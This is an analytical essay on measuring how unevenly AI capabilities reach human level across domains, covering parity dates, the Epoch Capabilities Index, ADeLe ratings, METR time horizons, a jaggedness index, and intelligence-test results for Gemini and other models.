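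The dates for fluid reasoning are sensitive to small changes in scores near 100%. Three volunteers scored 100% on VPCT, a test of predicting simple physical events from pictures. The curve never quite reaches 100%, and the Lab entered the score as 99.9%. On a test with slope 1, people are 4.6 units above the test's difficulty if they score 99%, 6.9 if they score 99.9%, and 9.2 if they score 99.99%. The Lab's fit allows for noise in the scores, which probably reduces the effect, but entering 99% or 99.99% instead could still noticeably change the human group's estimated ability.

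The Lab projected the dates by extending the recent rate of progress, measured over a year and a half. Its 95% intervals extend several years beyond the dates in the table, to about 2035 in the six runs, and are much wider for some abilities in the other four. The data end just before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 under the more generous of ARC Prize's two harnesses. AI may therefore reach the human levels in fluid reasoning earlier than the Lab projected.

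### Rating questions by what they demand

Another scale, ADeLe (short for Annotated-Demand-Levels), rates questions by what they demand rather than by what AI gets wrong. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 dimensions, from level 0 upwards, and some of its ratings were checked against people's. On the subject-knowledge dimensions, levels 1, 3 and 5 correspond to elementary school, high school and graduate study. In spatial reasoning, picturing where a thrown ball will land in a light wind is level 3.

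An AI model's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, provided the questions aren't harder in some other respect. Because the ratings describe the questions, adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores, although it would on the ECI.

The Policy Lab used ADeLe scores for 21 models to estimate trends over time. It combined the 18 dimensions into ten groups and, for each group, fitted a straight line through the scores of the best model at each date. To compare models with people, it used 183 questions that 13-to-14-year-olds had answered in TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. The Lab didn't have individual students' answers, so it defined a hypothetical student who gets a question right if at least 20% of real students did. This represents someone at about the top fifth of the class. The comparison worked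 for seven of the ten groups. Two of the others had too little data, and the third gave fragile results.

AI passed this student in all seven ability groups between mid-2023 and mid-2024. That spread of no more than about a year is much narrower than the spreads in the raw parity dates, and the scale doesn't depend on when tests were released. This is probably the best evidence that AI reached a given human level in many domains at close to the same time.

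However, ADeLe version 1.0 uses only text. It leaves out images, outside tools and long tasks in which a model has to act, so it excludes the kinds of tests on which AI has trailed people longest, such as reading clocks or doing housework. The dates in the seven groups are also closely related, because the same models answered questions from the same pool, and one strong new model can pass the student in several groups at once.

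The human level is also low. By the time of the Lab's study, the trend in every group had passed level 5, which on the subject-knowledge dimensions means graduate study. The battery has no questions rated above that level, so it can't show whether AI passed experts as evenly as it passed schoolchildren. The study's models also exclude Anthropic's Claude family.

### When domains reach the same task length

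METR's time horizon is a common scale with a natural unit, the time a task takes a person. In the July 2025 comparison that put computer use about two years behind, METR estimated horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes for software, science questions and mathematics contests. Assuming 100 minutes for those domains and two minutes, a fiftieth of that, for computer use gives approximate dates at which each reached the same horizon.

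| Task length | Software, science and mathematics | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | About March 2023 | March 2025 |
| 100 minutes | March 2025 | Early 2027, if the horizon doubles every four months |

The first date comes from the two-year lag, and the last is a projection. METR's doubling times for the faster domains ranged from two to six months, which would put computer use at 100 minutes between early 2026 and early 2028.

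OSWorld gives some reason to expect the earlier end of that range. In the OSWorld paper, more than 75% of the sampled failed attempts involved inaccurate mouse clicks, and AI went on to match the benchmark's human score in February 2026. But OSWorld's tasks take people only a few minutes, so that date is weak evidence about work lasting 100 minutes.

A two-year lag can change, because domains progress at different speeds. If software and Tesla's self-driving both started with a horizon of ten minutes, software would reach 320 minutes after five doublings, in 20 months. Self-driving would take more than eight years, almost seven years longer.

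In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, which take more than three years at four months each. If METR is right, the dates at which AI can do a day's work, for example, will be spread over at least that long across the economy, and longer where progress is slower.

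Task length doesn't work as a scale in every domain. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos 30 to 60 minutes long. Since length made so little difference, METR couldn't estimate a meaningful horizon for video.

### How release dates still affect the scales

Common scales remove the simplest effect of release dates, but they use many of the same benchmarks as the raw parity dates, and some bias remains. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests because few models do well on them. For example, if two tests have slope 2, a model with ability 2 scores about 2% on the one with difficulty 4 and 0.2% on the one with difficulty 5, and noise can easily hide the difference.

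The same error affects the estimated ability of people who took those tests. If a test appears 0.3 units harder than it is, the people who took it appear 0.3 units more able. If AI improves by 0.55 units a year, the estimated date when it passes them is then about six months too late. The Lab's highest human groups are the most exposed to this error because their positions depend on scores from FrontierMath and GeoBench, which Ho and colleagues list as released in 2025.

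The set of tests also changes over time. Epoch AI's benchmark database, the source of Ho and colleagues' scores, prioritizes tests that models haven't yet saturated. More than half of the benchmarks Ho and colleagues list came out in 2024 or 2025, about 40% between 2016 and 2022, and only GPQA Diamond in 2023. The scale's position in the years when AI passed the Lab's skilled generalists therefore depends on the models that took both older and newer tests.

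Ho and colleagues checked how much the choice of benchmarks matters by dropping some at random and refitting the scale 100 times. The estimated rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the refits. At those rates, AI would need between 1.6 and 2.3 years to reach a human group one unit ahead of it. This result is reassuring about the speed of progress, but the check doesn't cover the positions of the human groups, and it can't account for tests that nobody has written.

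They also looked for signs that companies had trained their models for particular tests. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results companies publish than on other recent benchmarks. This is equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Training for the test therefore probably doesn't shift the dates by much, unless it also affects the tests that companies don't report.

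It is less clear whether progress sped up. Ho and colleagues estimated that the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in the spring of 2024, which cut the time AI needs to gain one unit from almost three years to about a year and a half. However, their method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. Benchmark designers also respond to recent models, which could make progress look faster on newer tests. METR raises a similar concern about its own comparison, since researchers may choose domains likely to progress soon after a benchmark comes out.

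Finally, domains with more tests count for more. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two equally difficult halves would double its weight in the fit, even with the same questions. Their 38 benchmarks include many tests of mathematics and reasoning but none of robots, so the scale can't show when AI reaches human level in physical work.

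## Does a narrower spread of dates mean a less uneven model?

A narrower spread of dates doesn't necessarily mean a less uneven model, because the spread also depends on how fast AI is improving. The relationship is easy to work out on a common ability scale.

### From a gap in ability to a gap in dates

Suppose AI improves at the same rate, s, in two domains. It is d points below human level in the first and d + g points below in the second. It reaches human level after d/s years in the first domain and after (d + g)/s years in the second, so

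gap in dates = g/s

The starting distance d cancels out. Relative to people, AI stays g points weaker in the second domain than in the first before, between and after the two crossings.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides realistic values for s. Epoch AI scales the index so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and says that only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a ten-point gap would be about a fourfold difference in the length of task a model can do.

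Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. If AI is 10 points further from human level in one domain than in another, it reaches human level in the two domains 15 months apart at the older rate (10/8 of a year) and 8 months apart at the newer one (10/15). Someone who saw only the dates might conclude that AI's unevenness had almost halved, although the gap in ability was 10 points in both cases.

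If the speed changes between the two crossings, the gap between the dates falls between the gaps that the two speeds would each produce alone. Suppose AI reached human level in the first domain in October 2023. It would gain 4 of the 10 points by April 2024 and the other 6 in about five months, for a gap of about 11 months.

An analyst can also multiply a gap in dates by the speed of progress to estimate the gap in ability. If AI sped up from 8 points a year to 15, the gap in dates must fall by more than 47% for the gap in ability to narrow. AI reached human level on photographs and reading 2.9 years apart, and on question answering and computer use 2.2 years apart, a fall of 24%. At those two speeds, the older gap equals 23 points and the newer one 33, so the gap in ability grew even though the gap in dates shrank. This is only an illustration, because the estimates of speed begin in December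 2021, and nobody knows how many points a year AI was gaining in 2015.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain too. Epoch AI warns against relying on index values from before 2023. In an April 2026 report, it compared four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. According to Epoch AI, progress on METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, less than half the 90% on the index. A speed-up of 40% would shorten a gap in dates by only 29%.

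Speed also differs between kinds of model. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The best models without such reasoning have gained 6 points a year. At that slower rate, the same 10-point gap would put the crossings 20 months apart instead of nearly nine.

### When domains improve at different rates

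If AI improves at different rates in different domains, it can reach human level first in a domain where it started further behind. The time it takes in each domain is the starting gap divided by the yearly gain. In the table below, AI starts 10 points behind people in domain A and gains 5 points a year. In domain B it starts 24 points behind and gains 16 a year.

| Years from the start | A, relative to people | B, relative to people | Difference |
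|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −24 | 14 |
| 1.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | +8 | 8 |
| 4 | +10 | +40 | 30 |

AI starts much further behind humans in B than in A, but reaches human level in B six months earlier. The two dates are close only because AI's ability in B happened to overtake its ability in A near human level, so their closeness doesn't show that the system is even. Two years after AI reaches human level in A, the difference between the domains is twice what it was at the start.

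The spread of dates can even be zero while AI is very uneven. If B had started 32 points behind, AI would have reached human level in both domains in exactly two years, but the domains would have been 22 points apart at the start and again two years after the crossing.

Measured rates of progress in each domain would show whether this has happened. Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering don't provide these rates, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show a sudden jump in one domain, or one company's models pulling ahead in it, but not a lasting difference in speed between domains.

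### Which systems made the crossings

The g/s formula assumes that one AI, or at least one line of models, is improving in both domains. That assumption fails for the early crossings on MNIST, ImageNet and Switchboard, because a different specialised system reached human level on each.

The dates depend on where researchers put their effort. If Microsoft and IBM had started competing on Switchboard five years later, AI would probably have reached human level on it later, and the spread of dates would have changed without any program becoming more or less uneven.

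NISO's *AI Index Report 2024 Reveals Accelerating Activity* (2024), a notice from an American standards organisation, quotes the editor of Stanford's AI Index as writing that the systems released a few years earlier were limited in scope. Models became more general gradually. Around 2019, research groups took one language model, such as BERT, and trained a separate copy for each test. The six most recent crossings in the main table, from MMLU in December 2023 onwards, all came from general models that can attempt any of the written tests without further training.

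Those six crossings came from six models made by three companies, so they still don't describe one model. An analyst could instead follow a single company. OpenAI's models passed the human baselines on MMLU and MATH in September 2024, on GPQA Diamond in December 2024 and on OSWorld in March 2026, a range of 18 months. If any company's model counts, the range for the same four tests is 26 months, mainly because a Google model passed the MMLU baseline in December 2023.

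Combining scores from different models can also make AI look more even than any one model is. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page on the researcher who runs the index, gives September 2026 scores for GPT-6 Astra of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering. Astra's two scores are 6 points apart, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year. The best scores from any model, 170 and 167, are only 3 points apart. Epoch AI's margins of error are often several points wide, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact figures.

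Such differences can last for several generations. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better on software tests than their general scores predict. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general scores in that domain. These scores compare language models with each other and reflect how hard tasks are for AI, not for people, so a model with equal scores in two domains could still be far above human level in one and below it in the other.

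### An index based on scores

Morris and colleagues measure unevenness directly from one model's scores, with no dates at all. They first convert the score on each task into human standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of people's scores on the same task. They then limit z to a range from −C to C, with C = 3 as their example, so that one task on which AI is vastly better than people doesn't swamp the others. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the limited z-scores over N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

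J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

A model has an index of zero if it is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them on every task. Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, out of 15 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Mean z | 0.49 | 1.38 |
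| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. It fell by 0.6 because the newer model gained 1.49 on the visual puzzles and 0.30 on the mathematics exam. On this calculation, Gemini improved and became less uneven.

Morris and colleagues offer the figures to illustrate the method, and leave measuring real models to later research. Two tasks are too few to represent a model's abilities, and the human averages come from different kinds of people. The AIME average comes from people who entered a hard mathematics exam, whom the paper treats as experts, while the ARC-AGI-1 average comes from ordinary people online. If average adults did so badly on the AIME that both models reached the limit of 3, the index would be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

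The tests also have maximum scores. Full marks on the AIME give a z-score of 2.50, and full marks on ARC-AGI-1 give 1.57, so a model with full marks on both would have an index of 0.47. As models approach full marks on both tests, their index will move towards 0.47, however their underlying abilities change.

The index has a simple connection to parity dates. Suppose every z-score rises by s a year and none reaches a limit. AI then reaches the human average on each task −zᵢ/s years from now (a negative number means it has already done so), which gives

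standard deviation of parity dates = J/s

This extends the g/s formula to any number of domains. If a model has an index of 1.5 and gains one standard deviation a year, the dates at which it reaches human level have a standard deviation of 1.5 years. If it gains two standard deviations a year, the dates have a standard deviation of nine months, although the index is still 1.5.

### Six models on a human intelligence test

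*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* compares models with a single human population, which avoids mismatched groups. In the first of two experiments, the researchers adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard intelligence test, for six models from 2024. They left out tasks that require drawing or handling objects. Clinical psychologists scored the answers and converted the scores to the usual scale, on which people average 100 with a standard deviation of 15.

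The last column of the table applies the formula of Morris and colleagues to the three scores, with a limit of 3. The highest value three scores can produce is 2.83.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 | 2.70 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 2.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 | 2.35 |
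| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 | 2.77 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 | 2.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 2.01 |

All six models scored above the human average in verbal comprehension and working memory but below it in perceptual reasoning, which includes pattern puzzles and spotting what is missing from a picture. Five of them scored lower on perceptual reasoning than 99% of people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, at about the tenth percentile, but it was as bad as the others at spotting what is missing.

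Gemini 1.5 Pro was much better than Gemini 1.5 Flash at verbal tasks and no better at perceptual ones, so its index was higher, 2.77 against 2.35. Dates would show no difference between the two models, because both were above human level on the same two abilities and below it on the third.

### Six generations of Gemini

Many of those scores were at the top or bottom of the human scale, which made improvement hard to track. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote nine new tests modelled on the originals, with 428 questions in all and much harder items at the top end. They gave the tests to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. The table shows the Pro models on six of the nine tests.

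| Test | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96.7% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Reversing a string of numbers | 55.6% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 61.5% | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| The same kind of puzzle in pictures | 28.2% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 35.6% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 55.1% | 63.3% | 79.6% |

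Across all nine tests, the gap between the best and worst scores fell from 69 points to 20. Some of that fall must come from scores nearing the maximum, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored over 97% on seven of the tests. The researchers acknowledge that their tests are probably not sensitive enough for future models.

They conclude that the models learned algebra far more slowly from pictures than from words, and attribute this to an architecture that favours language. Their results support this conclusion only for the earlier models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 33 points lower with pictures, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of 39 questions right in both versions. They also describe the ability to organise a visual scene as largely stagnant. Scores on the missing-parts test stayed between 53% and 55% for the first three models but reached 80% with the last.

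Gemini 1.5 Pro was 27 points better at spotting missing parts than at algebra in pictures, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was 18 points better at the algebra. With a pass mark of 60%, Gemini passed the algebra first, with 2.5 Flash, and the missing parts one model later. With a pass mark of 50%, it passed the missing parts first. Each test has fewer than 50 questions, so the exact gaps are uncertain. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on missing parts, the 95% interval runs from 65% to 90%.

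No human group took the new tests, so the study doesn't show when Gemini passed people on any of them, or whether its profile became more like a person's. It found that one line of models became more even on a particular set of tests.

### What dates leave out, and what scores leave out

A parity date doesn't measure anything that happens after AI reaches human level. Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro answered every question correctly on the second experiment's four working-memory tests, which used strings of up to 1,600 digits or letters, compared with eight or nine in the human versions. The models had the whole string as text, whereas people hear it once and have to remember it. The models of 2024 had already passed people on working memory, so the parity date would be the same if Gemini could manage only 20 digits. The jaggedness index would rise with the lead, but only up to the limit of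 three standard deviations.

A parity date needs only one human score, but the index's z-scores also need the standard deviation of human scores, which few benchmarks report. The standard deviation affects how big a model's lead looks. If people average 90% on a test, a model that scores 98% is four standard deviations ahead when the human standard deviation is 2 points, but only one ahead when it is 8.

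Scores from one moment can't show how long a weakness lasted, either. A model might trail people by one standard deviation for six months or for ten years, and its index could be the same throughout. For someone deciding when to retrain workers in a domain, how long the weakness lasts may matter more than how large it is.

Neither measure shows whether a model makes mistakes on easy questions. Suppose people average 80 on a test of 100 questions, and two models both score 85. One misses the 15 hardest questions, while the other misses 15 scattered ones, including five that nearly everyone gets right. Both models have passed the human average and have the same z-score, but only the second would surprise someone who relied on it for simple work.

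*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats these scattered errors as the main practical problem. A model can answer one question correctly and then confidently answer a similar-looking one wrong, so it can be very good on average and still hard to use. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar. An analyst would need results for individual questions, from both models and people, to find such errors.

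A model's performance can also depend on how people run it. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists studies in which larger models did worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks, extra computation lowered accuracy, and performance collapsed as problems became harder. The frontier score does not show this variation because it takes the best result from any model in any setting, such as the one Gemini Ultra got with 32 attempts at each MMLU question.
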